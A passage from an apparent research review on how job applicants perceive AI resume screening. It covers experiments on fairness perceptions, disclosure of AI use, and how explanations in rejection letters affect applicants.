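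Newman, Fast and Harmon, in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020), proposed that the low ratings come from a belief that algorithms reduce people to numbers. People think an algorithm counts what can be counted and drops the context, and so decides on poorer information than a person would, even when the two reach the same decision. Four laboratory experiments and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation supported this explanation. *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* points to a related belief, that algorithms can't recognise what is unique about an applicant. In earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues on predicting students' performance, people thought algorithms were better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing qualities properly, but worse at spotting exceptions and underrated applicants.

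This objection is partly a factual claim about the software, and it is true of some software, such as the JobMatchAI skill extractor. It is weaker against a language model that reads the whole resume, though even then the employer usually gets a single number. A recruiter who skims also drops context, but participants in these studies did not seem to hold that against the recruiter.

### What applicants think the software is for

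Applicants also draw conclusions about the employer. Koch-Bayram and Kaibel (2023), in *Algorithms in personnel selection, applicants' attributions about organizations' intents and organizational attractiveness*, asked people why they thought a company screened resumes as it did. The study covered four possible motives: to hire good people, to look after applicants, to cut costs, and to exploit applicants.

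In the first experiment, 259 employed Americans saw screenshots of a German company's application site and then an email about who would screen their application. One group's email said a machine-learning algorithm would do it, and the other's said a company representative would. In the second, 342 people from several countries read about the company, uploaded their own anonymised resumes to what they took to be its job site, and received a similar email. The table gives the effect of being told that an algorithm would do the screening as Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

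| What participants thought of the employer | Read a scenario | Uploaded a resume |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to hire good people | 0.80 lower | 0.34 lower |
| It cares about applicants' well-being | 0.82 lower | 0.47 lower |
| It wants to cut costs | 0.82 higher | 0.27 higher |
| It exploits applicants | 0.91 higher | 0.26 higher |
| It is an attractive place to work | 0.96 lower | 0.20 lower |

The effect had the same direction throughout, but the loss of attractiveness was almost five times as large among people who only read a scenario. They had little besides the email to go on, while the others also knew something about the company and had made the effort to apply. The two experiments also used different recruitment sites and nationalities, so the upload may not fully explain the gap. Still, the difference is a reason to be careful with the very large effects in short vignettes.

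The second experiment also varied what the company said it was trying to do. When its description emphasised control and low costs, the company's attractiveness fell by 0.42 compared with a neutral description, about twice the drop caused by the algorithm. A description that emphasised quality and care raised attractiveness by 0.25, but that could have been due to chance.

Mirowska and Mesnet (2022) heard similar suspicions in interviews with 33 people, some of whom thought that using AI could mean a company had problems in its HR department or wasn't interested in exceptional applicants. The suspicion about costs has some basis. Among UK employers in the King's College London survey who used AI for any purpose, 62% gave productivity as a main reason, 52% quality or accuracy, and 37% cost. An employer that tells applicants it bought the software purely for their benefit is probably leaving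 out other reasons.

### Why some people prefer the software

Not every study finds that people think software is less fair. Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) found that students rated an algorithm for university admissions as procedurally fairer than people making the same decisions. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reviews several hiring studies in which some applicants, often women, preferred software. The studies differ in so many ways that it is difficult to say how much each difference matters.

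Distrust may depend partly on the task. Lee (2018) found that people thought an algorithm about as fair as a manager at mechanical work such as scheduling shifts, but less fair at hiring or evaluating staff. University admission based on grades seems closer to mechanical work. Resume screening is somewhere in between, because checking for a payroll certificate is mechanical but recognising promise takes judgment. A study that describes the software as checking requirements may therefore find less distrust than one that describes it as picking the best people.

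The outcome applicants expect also matters. Fumagalli and colleagues (2022) found that high performers may prefer an algorithm because they think it rewards merit, while lower performers prefer a recruiter, who might give more weight to personal qualities than to performance. Both preferences are sensible for someone who wants the job, and the instrumental account of fairness would predict both.

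Ratings also depend on how a vignette describes the human and the software. Vignettes that refer only to "the hiring manager" don't mention a backlog, prejudices or limited time to read, so a low rating for software partly reflects a favorable picture of the human alternative. Pethig and Kroenung (2023) found that women's preference for an algorithm grew when the human alternative was a man. Details about the software can have a similar effect. Dargnies and colleagues found that people accepted an algorithm more readily once they knew that it ignored gender.

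This probably also explains the role of past discrimination. In two 2023 studies, one by Koch-Bayram and colleagues and one by Schulte Steinberg and Hohenberger, women's preference for AI was stronger among those who believed it could reduce bias or who had faced discrimination at work. Someone whom a recruiter has treated badly doesn't imagine a kind and careful recruiter. Her preference is reasonable given her experience, but the software may still treat her unfairly.

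### Who still applies

Distrust matters much more to employers if it keeps people from applying. In the first study of *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures*, participants rated screening by an algorithm less than half as fair as screening by a manager, but the two groups said they were about as likely to apply and found the job advertisement about as attractive. However, they were responding to a scenario, so their answers had no consequences for them and they had no other job to apply for.

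In an experiment with real money, Irlenbusch and colleagues recruited 1,191 UK residents through Prolific, a site that supplies research participants. The participants did some timed arithmetic, then answered three written questions as if applying for a job, about their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. Each person competed with three others and chose whether to apply under each of four ways of scoring the answers. The scorers were either paid human participants or GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. An applicant with the top score in the group earned £16, other applicants earned nothing, and anyone who stayed out received a guaranteed £4. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would apply if their chance of coming first was above one in four, which is the average participant's chance.

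| Who scored the application | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 33.39% | 33.11% |
| A person who saw GPT-4o's score | 31.02% | 32.44% |
| GPT-4o, which saw a person's score | 29.83% | 30.95% |
| GPT-4o alone | 28.81% | 29.95% |

When GPT-4o replaced the human evaluator, applications fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. For both sexes together, they fell by 2.8 points when GPT-4o decided after seeing a person's score, and by 1.5 points when a person decided after seeing GPT-4o's score. The first of these falls was statistically significant, but the second could have been chance. So involving a human was not enough to prevent the fall, but letting the human make the final decision seems to have helped. This fits Newman and colleagues' finding that a partnership between human and algorithm seems fairer only if the human decides by default.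 Wang and colleagues' job seekers also preferred human involvement.

The paper emphasises the larger fall among women, but the two falls differ by only 1.4 points, and each is uncertain enough that the difference could be chance. Even if the difference is real, it did not change the mix of applicants much. Women made up 49.7% of those who applied to a human scorer and 48.6% of those who applied to GPT-4o.

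Attitudes to competition made a clearer difference. Participants had earlier chosen between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a winner-takes-all contest. Men who chose the contest applied about equally often whoever did the scoring. When GPT-4o scored alone, applications from people who had avoided the contest fell from 20.3% to 15.8% for men and from 23.4% to 19.2% for women. Applications from these women seemed to fall even when a person had the final say, though that result was only marginally reliable.

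Those same women, who had avoided the contest, received better scores from GPT-4o than any other group. The researchers knew this because they scored everyone's answers, including those of people who stayed out. Many of the women GPT-4o put off were therefore avoiding scoring that would have favoured them, which is close to algorithm aversion in the strict sense. The paper also describes the women who had avoided the contest as the group that applied least often, but its figures show that men who had avoided the contest applied even less when GPT-4o scored alone.

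It is less clear that distrust caused the fall. A questionnaire after the decisions measured attitudes including trust in AI and how objective people thought it was. Across the full sample, none of these attitudes predicted whether someone applied, but the score people expected to get did. The analysis tested whether people who trusted AI applied more often across all four kinds of scoring, not whether they were less put off than others when GPT-4o took over the scoring, so it can't rule out distrust as a cause.

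Other features of the experiment limit what employers can learn from it. Participants considered the four kinds of scoring one after another, which made the scorer hard to ignore, while actual applicants often don't know who will read their resumes. The participants' average age was 44. They stood to win £16 rather than a salary, and someone who needs work may apply regardless of what she thinks of the software.

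Greenhouse's figures look much higher. In the Axios article, 38% of US applicants said they had walked away from a job because it included an AI interview. In the experiment, GPT-4o deterred about 12% of the people who would otherwise have applied. An interview with a machine is more demanding than having one read a resume. The results are also closer than they look, because the survey counts anyone who has ever walked away. If an applicant dropped out of 12% of the hiring processes that involved AI, the chance that she had dropped out at least once after four of them would be 1 − 0.88<sup>4</sup>, or about 40%. A large share of people can therefore truthfully say they have walked away once, even if each employer loses only a few applicants.

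Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found the opposite effect in actual recruitment in the technology sector. According to Irlenbusch and colleagues, telling applicants that AI would assess them could more than double the share of women among the top applicants, largely because women believed that AI would be more objective than a person. Women had grounds for this belief, since human evaluators in the study scored them lower than men when names were visible. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, and also when evaluators saw the AI's scores alongside the names.

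The two results are compatible if women compare the software with the recruiter they expect to meet. A woman applying for a technology job may expect prejudice and think software could help her avoid it. The participants in the online experiment did arithmetic for strangers and may not have expected prejudice, which would fit with the finding that telling them whether the scorer would know their gender made no reliable difference to how many applied. Women may also draw conclusions about a company from its announcement that it uses AI, and Avery and colleagues can't fully separate that from the effect of the assessment itself. On present evidence, a technology company that says it uses AI might attract more women, while an employer in a field where women expect fair treatment might lose a few applicants of both sexes.

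### Adapting, refusing and going round

Most people who dislike the software still apply, but some change their approach. In a July 2026 survey by the staffing company Indeed Flex, *Nearly Two-Thirds of Workers Believe AI Is Reducing Entry-Level Hiring*, 59% of workers said they had changed their application process, and 22% said they used AI tools such as ChatGPT to help with resumes, cover letters or applications. Workers may have made these changes for reasons other than distrust.

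*AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes in more detail how people adapt. The researchers interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people, 10 of them unemployed, for about an hour each between June and September 2024. One participant pasted job descriptions into a word-cloud generator, which lists words by frequency, and put the most common ones in her cover letter. This also meant she didn't have to remember a long advertisement. Another asked ChatGPT which keywords it would look for. Both were trying to get past a filter that they believed stood between them and a human reader.

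If enough applicants do this, the keyword filter will measure who knows about keyword filters instead of who has the skills. An employer might then adopt stricter software, giving applicants more reason for distrust.

Participants described rejection by software as fast and impersonal. One said a person might forgive a badly formatted resume, but AI would follow its rules. Another felt that her worth as a worker depended on passing automated gates that had nothing to do with the job. Some also feared that software would judge their resume's layout, which they could not see. This worry is realistic, given how parsers handle columns and sidebars, and a blind applicant would find it harder to fix the layout than Ana would.

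Nobody checked which employers used AI, and some of the complaints fit older technology. One participant worried that AI would discard everyone who answered that they don't drive. If a form does that, it is using an ordinary knockout question. Other barriers come before any screening. If a screen reader can't read the application form, a blind applicant is stopped there, however fair the scoring is. Imteyaz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers can complete job applications on their own.

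The participant who worried about the driving question had also stopped using AI in her own job search. She wanted employers to have a person read her application, and hoped to set an example. Employers can't notice a protest like this, and she may get fewer interviews if other applicants are using ChatGPT to tailor every letter.

Some participants judged the employer by its application process. One, who had met obstacles at the first stage, took them as a sign that accessibility wasn't a priority there and wondered what else he would face if he got the job. He distrusted the employer, and unlike most of the suspicions that Koch-Bayram and Kaibel measured, his came from his own experience. A form that works with a screen reader might reduce this kind of distrust, but giving better reasons for a rejection would do little.

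Others avoided the system altogether. One participant preferred to hear about jobs from friends, because knowing somebody could get her in the door, and several learned about hiring software from other blind job seekers. An applicant with a recommendation may never be screened by the software, whether or not she trusts it. But this only works for people with the right friends, and one participant said that nobody in his circle talked much about LinkedIn, let alone how to get a job through it.

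## Telling applicants in advance how AI is used

Applicants who know nothing about an employer's screening have to guess how it works. Some try to guess the keywords, and others guess that the company is saving money at their expense. An employer could spare them this by explaining the screening before they apply. Explaining older selection methods improved applicants' opinions of employers, but with AI the effect depends on what the employer explains.

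### Notice, process information and process justification

Notice tells applicants that the employer uses AI. Process information describes what the AI analyses and how, without arguing for it. Process justification gives the employer's reasons for using it and for thinking that it suits the job. Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Spare me the details*, separated process information from process justification, which earlier experiments had mixed together. For Ana's payroll job, the three might look like this:

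| | What the job advertisement might say |
|---|---|
| Notice | "We use AI to screen applications for this post." |
| Process information | "The software extracts your jobs, dates, skills and certificates from your resume. It gives points for payroll experience, four payroll skills and a payroll certificate, and rejects anyone who scores below 70." |
| Process justification | "We use the software so that every applicant faces the same criteria, which our payroll managers took from the duties of the job." |

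The notice gives Ana nothing to act on, and it may mislead her a little, because "AI" suggests something more sophisticated than the simple addition that produces her score. From the process information, she learns that the certificate matters, but not that the system could miss it in a sidebar. The process justification gives her a reason to accept the procedure, if she believes it.

Many people who deal with AI at work or in recruitment don't recall anyone telling them about it. *Transparency in the datafied workplace* (Rigotti, Alves Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,317 responses from the EU, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey, and bases its main results on the 4,024 people who answered in November 2023. Of these, 45.7% said they had received information about the AI they dealt with, 27.2% said they had not, and 27.1% could not remember. Among those who had received information,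 71% had learned why the organisation used AI, 61% how it would use their data, and 48% how the AI worked. So organisations seem to explain why they use AI (process justification) more often than how the process works (process information).

The survey covers employees as well as applicants, and applicants seem to hear less. By calculation from the published totals, about 22% of people who had encountered AI only in recruitment recalled receiving any information, compared with about 54% of those who had encountered it only at work. The 14% that Rigotti and colleagues report is a different measure, the share of informed people who had encountered AI only in recruitment. The sample was mostly young and highly educated. Even 22% may be too high, because applicants who don't know that AI screened their resumes can't report it.

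### The older expectation

Gilliland's rules for hiring already included information about the procedure and honesty, and for a long time the evidence supported them. *Effects of explanations on applicant reactions* (Truxillo, Bodner and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 samples from experiments and quasi-experiments, with 3,481 people in total. Applicants who received an explanation thought the procedure was fairer and had a better opinion of the organisation. They were also more motivated when they took a test, which apparently raised their scores on tests of cognitive ability. The effect on fairness was larger in the field than in the laboratory, so it did not vanish when people had a job at stake.

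*To justify or excuse?* (2003) combined 54 samples and found that explanations also matter for decisions in general, with strong effects on how fair people judged a decision and on whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew.

A 2003 experiment by LaHuis and colleagues, cited by Langer and colleagues, had already suggested that more detail is not always better. A short statement that a cognitive ability test was relevant to the job made the test seem fairer than a detailed account of how the employer had established its relevance. Most people know roughly what a cognitive test is, so the detail contained little that could alarm them, but they know much less about software that analyzes their face.

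### Two experiments on automated interviews

Langer, König and Fitili (2017), in *Information as a double-edged sword*, asked 120 German students to imagine that a company liked their application and had invited them to an online interview with a virtual character. Half of them also read a list of what the program could do, such as recognising eye contact, crossed arms and pauses in speech, and why several of these abilities were useful. Everyone then watched a video of the virtual character interviewing a nervous applicant, and rated the procedure and the company.

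The students who had read the list felt better informed and more honestly treated, and found the procedure more transparent, but they did not find the company more attractive. The statistical analysis split this result into two opposite effects. Students who felt better informed and more openly treated also liked the company more, by a little under 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Among students who felt equally informed and openly treated, those who had read the list liked the company about 0.3 points less. The analysis doesn't show why, and the first effect rests on a correlation between ratings, which may have other causes.

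About half of the participants studied computer science or a related subject. These students reacted much like the others, although they presumably knew that a camera can detect a smile. Unfamiliarity with the technology is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The list mixed description with reasons, so it was unclear which did the harm. Langer and colleagues separated the two in the 2021 experiment, which used the same video and divided 124 German students into four groups of 31. All four groups learned that a virtual character would conduct the interview, so the first group in the table was told this too. The process information listed what the program could analyse, such as facial movement, gestures and pitch of voice. The process justification gave reasons, for example that the program could infer personality traits that help to assess whether someone suits the job. Fairness,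 transparency and attractiveness are scored from 1 to 5, and the other two measures from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Notice only | Process information | Process justification | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2.72 | 2.31 | 3.00 | 2.81 |
| Transparency | 2.84 | 3.08 | 2.97 | 2.71 |
| Unease ("emotional creepiness") | 3.37 | 4.08 | 3.00 | 3.83 |
| Privacy concerns | 4.38 | 5.07 | 4.49 | 4.85 |
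| Attractiveness of the company | 2.95 | 2.63 | 3.06 | 2.99 |

The clearest result was that process information made people more uneasy, whether or not a justification came with it. Process information also raised privacy concerns. Students who read only the justification thought the interview fairer than those who received process information, with or without a justification. They also rated it fairer on average than the notice-only group, 3.00 against 2.72, but with 31 people in each group, a gap that size could easily be chance.

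As a group, the students who received any kind of extra information did not find the company more attractive than those who received only the notice. Nor did the information reliably make the hiring procedure seem more transparent. The group that read the most rated the procedure's transparency lowest on average, though that difference might be due to chance and the rating was based on only two questions.

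The two experiments disagree about unease. In the 2021 experiment, people who read both the description and the reasons felt more uneasy than people who received only notice. In the 2017 experiment, a very similar text made no difference to unease or privacy concerns. Both samples were small, and most of the 2021 participants studied psychology. Explaining the technology did not make the company more attractive in either experiment, so that finding is more dependable.

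### Giving reasons, in writing and on video

Köchling and Wehner (2022), in *Better explaining the benefits why AI?*, tested justification on people closer to the labour market. All 200 participants had jobs in Germany, and their average age was 45, though only two had ever encountered AI in a selection procedure. They read about a fictitious company that screened CVs and recorded video interviews before inviting people to a final interview with its staff.

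In one version, staff did the screening. In the other three, AI did it, and the company gave either no reasons for using AI, written reasons, or the same reasons in a short video presented by an HR employee in an office. The reasons were faster feedback, more objectivity, an equal chance for everyone, more consistency and a more diverse pool of applicants. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 7.

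| Average rating | Staff screen | AI, no reasons | AI, written reasons | AI, reasons on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.82 | 3.79 | 4.20 | 4.76 |
| Unease | 3.76 | 4.84 | 4.66 | 3.88 |
| Personal treatment | 3.80 | 2.64 | 3.00 | 3.95 |
| Attractiveness of the company | 4.27 | 3.22 | 3.72 | 3.94 |
| Intention to go on with the application | 4.20 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 3.97 |

Compared with AI screening without reasons, the video reliably improved every rating except attractiveness. Written reasons improved all five averages, but each gain could have been due to chance. Köchling and Wehner also found no reliable difference between the video version and screening by staff, but this doesn't show that the video cancelled out the effect of AI. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and participants still rated the company a third of a point less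 attractive with the video than with staff screening.

The video also showed applicants an HR employee. No participants saw a video in which the employee welcomed them without giving reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of a friendly face. An earlier study that Köchling and Wehner cite found that applicants were more attracted to an organisation that welcomed them by video than to one that used a picture and text. The large gain in personal treatment also suggests that the face mattered. Still, an employer would get both benefits from a two-minute video, which is cheap to make.

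The reason a company gives for using AI can also affect how fair people think it is. In *How To Improve Fairness Perceptions of AI in Hiring*, Hunkenschroer and Lütge (2021) gave 404 Americans a description of a company that interviewed applicants with AI. Some read that AI can reduce human bias, while the others read about efficiency. Those who read about bias thought the interview fairer, but the difference accounted for only about 1% of the variation in ratings. The gain also seemed smaller when a person could overrule the AI, though this was only marginally reliable. That may be because a recruiter who can overrule the AI can bring the bias back in.

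Reasons that concern applicants therefore seem to work slightly better than reasons that concern the employer. Similarly, in an experiment by Koch-Bayram and Kaibel, a company became less attractive when it stressed control and low costs. But employers often buy the software to save time, so an employer that describes only the benefits to applicants may get better ratings than one that gives its full reasons.

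### Showing the formula

Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, tested whether details of an algorithm change what people choose when money is at stake. In their online experiment, 744 people in the US played the role of workers. They solved pattern puzzles, counted zeros in grids, and then did a "job" that combined the two. Each worker competed with another for a hire worth 50 pence, and chose whether an algorithm or another participant, playing a manager, should decide between them. The algorithm picked the stronger worker 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the managers.

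Workers in the first group knew that the algorithm used their scores on the two tasks and their gender, and 47% chose it. In the second group, the algorithm ignored gender and the workers knew this. The share rose to 59%. The third group faced the original algorithm and also saw its formula:

Predicted job score = 0.33 × puzzle score + 0.39 × counting score − 0.35 if the worker is a man + 2.6

A woman who solved 4 puzzles and 6 counting tasks had a predicted score of 6.26, while a man with the same results had 5.91, so the algorithm would hire her. The formula included gender because women in the experiment did slightly better at the job than men with the same results on the first two tasks.

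In this third group, 51% chose the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who weren't shown the formula, which is not a reliable difference. The true effect could range from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 13. Few applicants will get an explanation as complete as this one, and no employer that uses a language model could reduce the model to a one-line formula. If showing people the full, accurate formula has so little effect, a paragraph about "advanced matching technology" is unlikely to do better.

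The second group's larger gain came from using a different algorithm rather than from describing the same one better. Disclosure was still necessary, since workers could not have responded to a change they did not know about. But an employer whose software does something applicants object to would probably gain more by stopping the practice and telling them than by explaining it carefully.

The version of *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* published in *Management Science* reports a similar pattern among the managers. Seeing the formula did not make them more willing to leave hiring to the algorithm. Learning how many of their own choices had been correct raised the share willing to do so from 34% to 50%, because most had overestimated their own accuracy. Nobody has an equally simple message for applicants. The closest would be a comparison of how often the software and the recruiters wrongly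 reject qualified people, which few employers could supply.

### Honest treatment and a fair procedure

An explanation can improve people's opinion of how the employer treated them more than their opinion of the software. In *Perceived algorithmic fairness*, Ochmann, Michels and colleagues (2024) invited 801 people to apply for well-paid places in future market research, which was closer to a real application than reading a scenario. They varied how much applicants learned about the algorithm and how human it seemed. Both changes affected perceived interpersonal and informational fairness more than the perceived fairness of the procedure or the result.

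This is much the same as the positive half of the mixed 2017 result, in which informed students felt they were treated more openly. The reaction is also sensible, because applicants learn from a clear explanation that the employer was willing to explain. They still have to decide whether the procedure itself is any good.

Some experiments find much larger benefits because they change several things at once. In a 2026 experiment, 74 final-year students each watched one of five videos about a job application. Students who saw AI and people share the work, in a video that stressed transparency, checks against bias, human oversight and a fair outcome, trusted the screening more than students who saw AI work alone. Only about 15 students watched each video, and a fair outcome would improve people's opinion of any procedure, so the result is weak evidence of what transparency contributed.

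### Why information can backfire

Describing the AI to applicants may show them that its criteria are doubtful. The students who read that a program could analyse crossed arms might well have asked what crossed arms have to do with the job. Langer and colleagues suggest that people who receive no details assume the technology works, because otherwise the company would not use it. Newman and colleagues were also surprised to find that listing the features an automated interview analyses could make it seem less fair.

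Justification can help here because it explains why the employer uses software, a question that the description raises. If the reason is good, Ana will find it harder to think that a recruiter should have read her resume, and on Folger's account she would then resent a rejection less.

Information can also draw attention to privacy. Someone expecting an online interview may not wonder what will happen to a recording of her voice until she reads that the program measures its pitch. Information can also be too long, and Langer and colleagues think the students who read both texts may have felt overwhelmed. These explanations are all plausible, but the experiments recorded ratings, not what people were thinking as they read.

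Telling applicants only that AI is used may also change how they present themselves. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people who believe AI is assessing them emphasise their analytical qualities and play down intuition and emotion. Ana might delete a line about calming colleagues whose pay had arrived late, and add one about spreadsheets. Neither change would affect her score under her employer's points rule. But an employer that used a language model to read the whole resume could miss the social skills it was looking for and conclude that its applicants lacked them.

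Telling applicants the criteria might prevent this, because they wouldn't have to guess what an AI scores highly. It also makes resumes easier to tailor. If Ana knows that the fourth skill is worth 10 points, she may remember that she has used that program, but someone who has never used it may claim it too. The employer would need to check the claim later, as it should anyway.

Information that lowers applicants' opinion of a company can still be useful to them. If they think less of a company because it judges them by the pitch of their voice, their opinion is better founded than it was before. Employers have different interests, and Langer and colleagues acknowledge that their results could tempt companies to say less, even where the law requires them to say something. Saying nothing also has drawbacks. Most job seekers in Monster's survey already worried about filters, so an employer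 that says nothing can't assume that applicants expect a recruiter to read their applications carefully.

### From interviews to resumes

The evidence against process information comes mainly from studies of job interviews rather than resume screening. Both virtual-character experiments and Hunkenschroer and Lütge's experiment concerned software that analysed faces and voices. The company in Köchling and Wehner's study used AI on both CVs and recorded interviews, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two bothered people. In Dargnies and colleagues' experiment, the workers had test scores instead of resumes.

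Applicants would probably react less negatively to a description of resume screening. They choose what to put in a resume, but they can't easily control their eye movements. Counting years of payroll experience for a payroll job is also easy to justify. And Hunkenschroer and Lütge found that people thought an AI interview slightly fairer as an early screen than as the final decision, which suggests they tolerate AI a little more at the stage when resumes are screened.

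However, the students in the interview experiments had just read that their qualifications suited the post, encouragement that applicants facing resume screening haven't had. Some resume software would also be hard to describe attractively. An employer using a model trained on past hiring might have to write, "The software estimates how closely you resemble people whom employers shortlisted before", and applicants could reasonably find that as doubtful as a program that counts smiles.

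The interview experiments also did not cover how process information can help applicants get an accurate reading, which matters more for resumes. An interviewee can do little about software that measures her pauses. But if Ana had been told "Our software may misread resumes with more than one column", she would have moved her certificate and job dates into a single column, and her score would have been 90.

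## Giving a rejected applicant reasons

Ana's employer gave her no such warning, so the rejection email is her first chance to discover that the software misread her resume. Whether she can depends on the reasons it gives. Unlike process information, reasons come after the decision and concern one applicant. An employer could describe its scoring rule perfectly in the job advertisement without telling Ana how the rule applied to her.

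### Four letters to Ana

The software credited Ana with two years of payroll experience, three skills and no certificate, and scored her 46 out of 100 against a cut-off of 70. The employer could send her any of four kinds of letter.

A generic rejection message gives no reason. A comparison describes the applicants who succeeded. A breakdown lists the points the applicant lost on each criterion. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

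| Kind of letter | What Ana might read | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Generic regret | "We are sorry that we cannot take your application further." | Nothing |
| Comparison | "The applicants we are interviewing have a payroll certificate and at least four years of payroll experience." | She fits the description too, but can't see why the employer thinks otherwise |
| Breakdown | "You scored 46 out of 100. You lost 24 points on payroll experience, 20 on the certificate and 10 on skills." | The employer has no record of her certificate, and something is wrong with her years of experience |
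| Counterfactual | "If our record had shown five years of payroll experience instead of two, you would have scored 70 and gone through." | Three of her years are missing, but she learns nothing about the certificate |

Ana would probably find the comparison the most infuriating. She would see that she was as well qualified as the people the company invited, but she would have to guess whether it had made a mistake or was hiding its real reason. The breakdown shows both errors in her score. She holds the certificate, so she shouldn't have lost 20 points for lacking it, and if she knows that each year is worth 8 points, she can work out that the missing 24 points are for three missing years.

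The employer also has to choose which counterfactual to send, because several are true. Ana was 24 points short. Three more recorded years would have brought her to the pass mark of 70, but she would also have passed with the certificate and one more year (74 points), the certificate and the fourth skill (76), or the fourth skill and two more years (72). Each of these includes something she already has, so any of them could alert her to a mistake, but only the certificate and the extra year would alert her to both mistakes.

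If the employer turned the counterfactual into advice, such as "You would have a better chance with three more years of payroll experience", Ana would count from five years instead of two and conclude that the company wanted eight. To be useful to her, the letter has to include how much experience the employer thinks she has.

Suppose another applicant, Ben, also scores 46, and his record correctly lists two years' experience, three skills and no certificate. A letter about five years of experience would be true for him but not much help, since he would have to wait three years to act on it. The letter about the certificate and the fourth skill would help him more, because he could perhaps get both within a few months. The employer can't tell from the record whether an applicant is in Ana's position or Ben's. A breakdown that also gave the cut-off and the recorded facts would help both, because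 Ana could spot the errors and Ben could work out his quickest route to 70.

### Rejection letters from human recruiters

The best-known experiments on such letters predate AI screening. In *Improving Applicants' Reactions to Rejection Letters*, Gilliland, Groth and colleagues (2001) used them to test fairness theory. Folger and Cropanzano developed this theory from Folger's idea that people resent a loss most when they can imagine having won. According to the theory, people judge a bad result unfair when they believe that they would have been better off if things had gone differently, and that the decision-maker could and should have acted differently.

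An explanation can weaken any of these beliefs. A comparison with the person who got the job makes it harder for rejected applicants to believe they would have been hired. Learning of a hiring freeze persuades them that the employer could not have hired them. A description of a careful selection procedure suggests that the employer acted as it should.

In the first experiment, volunteers from a jury pool imagined they had lost their jobs and applied for a senior marketing post at a large company. The company used a slightly inadequate selection procedure and rejected them. Participants rated the decision, the procedure and their personal treatment as fairer when the rejection letter described the successful applicant's qualifications. A letter that described only the merits of the procedure did not change any of these ratings. In a later scenario experiment with business students, two explanations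 improved ratings of the decision and of personal treatment more than one did, but a third made no further difference.

The field experiment involved 254 people who had applied for an academic post that a university then put on hold for budget reasons. All of them read that the university could not hire anyone, and half also read why. Those who knew the reason thought the procedure fairer and were more than twice as likely to apply to the university again. Reapplying takes effort, so it is stronger evidence than a fairness rating. However, someone who knows that a budget freeze stopped the search also has a practical reason to try again once the money returns. An employer that interviews ten of three hundred applicants can't give the other 290 that explanation.

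Romero (2004), in *The impact of explanations in rejection letters on perceptions of fairness*, tested rejection emails on 1,069 applicants whom a large company in the American Midwest had turned down at the resume stage, a position much closer to Ana's. Each received the company's standard email, either alone or with an explanation of its reliable selection procedure, the conditions that prevented it from hiring, or both. A week later Romero posted them a survey, and 160 replied. The wording made no reliable difference to anything he measured. The average rating for the fairness of the decision was between 2.58 and 2.78 out of 5 for all four emails.

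With about 40 replies for each email, the study could have missed a modest effect. But people who received the longer emails were also no more likely to agree that the company had explained itself adequately. They may have skimmed the extra text or taken it for boilerplate. Participants in a scenario experiment have little else to read, so they probably pay more attention to an extra sentence than someone with an inbox full of rejections would.

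Romero left the comparison out of the experiment, partly for reasons that apply to resume software too. The company was filling many different jobs, applicants might sue if they thought they were better qualified than the people described, and some rejections went out before the company had found anyone suitable. When software rejects people within minutes of their applying, the employer doesn't yet have anyone to compare them with. Ana's employer could send the comparison only if it delayed its rejections until it had chosen whom to interview.

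A larger field experiment tested short phrases that employers commonly use. For *Rejection Communication and Women's Job-Search Persistence*, Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021) worked with a staffing company in India. Over 26 weeks, the company sent each rejected applicant one of three text messages, chosen at random. One said the people selected were "closer matches for the position", another said they were "better qualified", and the third gave no reason. The researchers counted how many of the rejected applicants applied for another job with the company within two months.

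| Message | Women who applied again | Men who applied again |
|---|---|---|
| "Closer matches" | 10.8% | 12.0% |
| "Better qualified" | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| No reason | 7.3% | 12.9% |

The "closer matches" message nearly closed the gap between how often women and men reapplied, while men reapplied about equally often whichever message they received. Only about 480 women received each message, so the result needs repeating before an employer relies on it. In a separate survey, people tended to find "better qualified" demeaning or rude and the message that gave no reason vague, but thought "closer matches" was polite. In slides for a later talk under the same title, Bapna, Benson and colleagues noted that men and women had judged the messages similarly, so politeness alone doesn't explain why the message affected only how often women reapplied.

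The company chose the wording of its messages at random, so none of them contained information about an applicant's own case. A courteous phrase that would fit any rejection apparently still changed what some women did. Such a phrase might also encourage Ana to apply again with the same two-column resume.

### When an AI sends the reason

Malin and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected by an AI?*, adapted the jury-pool scenario to AI. They asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine themselves as Ms or Mr Huber, who applies to be a senior marketing manager. The application goes badly, with interview questions that seem too personal, and ends with a rejection email. Half read that an AI chatbot had held the interview and chosen who advanced, and the other half that a human recruiter had. Within each half, some received only the rejection, while the others also learned that the top applicants had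 at least 15 years of experience in the field, along with senior management and industry experience.

Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (fully agree). The last column of the table gives the estimated gain from adding the reason to the AI's rejection, adjusted for age, education and other factors.

| Average rating | Recruiter, no reason | AI, with reason | Gain for the AI from giving a reason |
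|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the decision | 2.18 | 2.18 | 0.34 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 2.12 | 2.10 | 0.40 |
| Personal treatment | 2.06 | 2.21 | 0.55 |
| Willingness to recommend the company | 1.75 | 1.86 | 0.38 |

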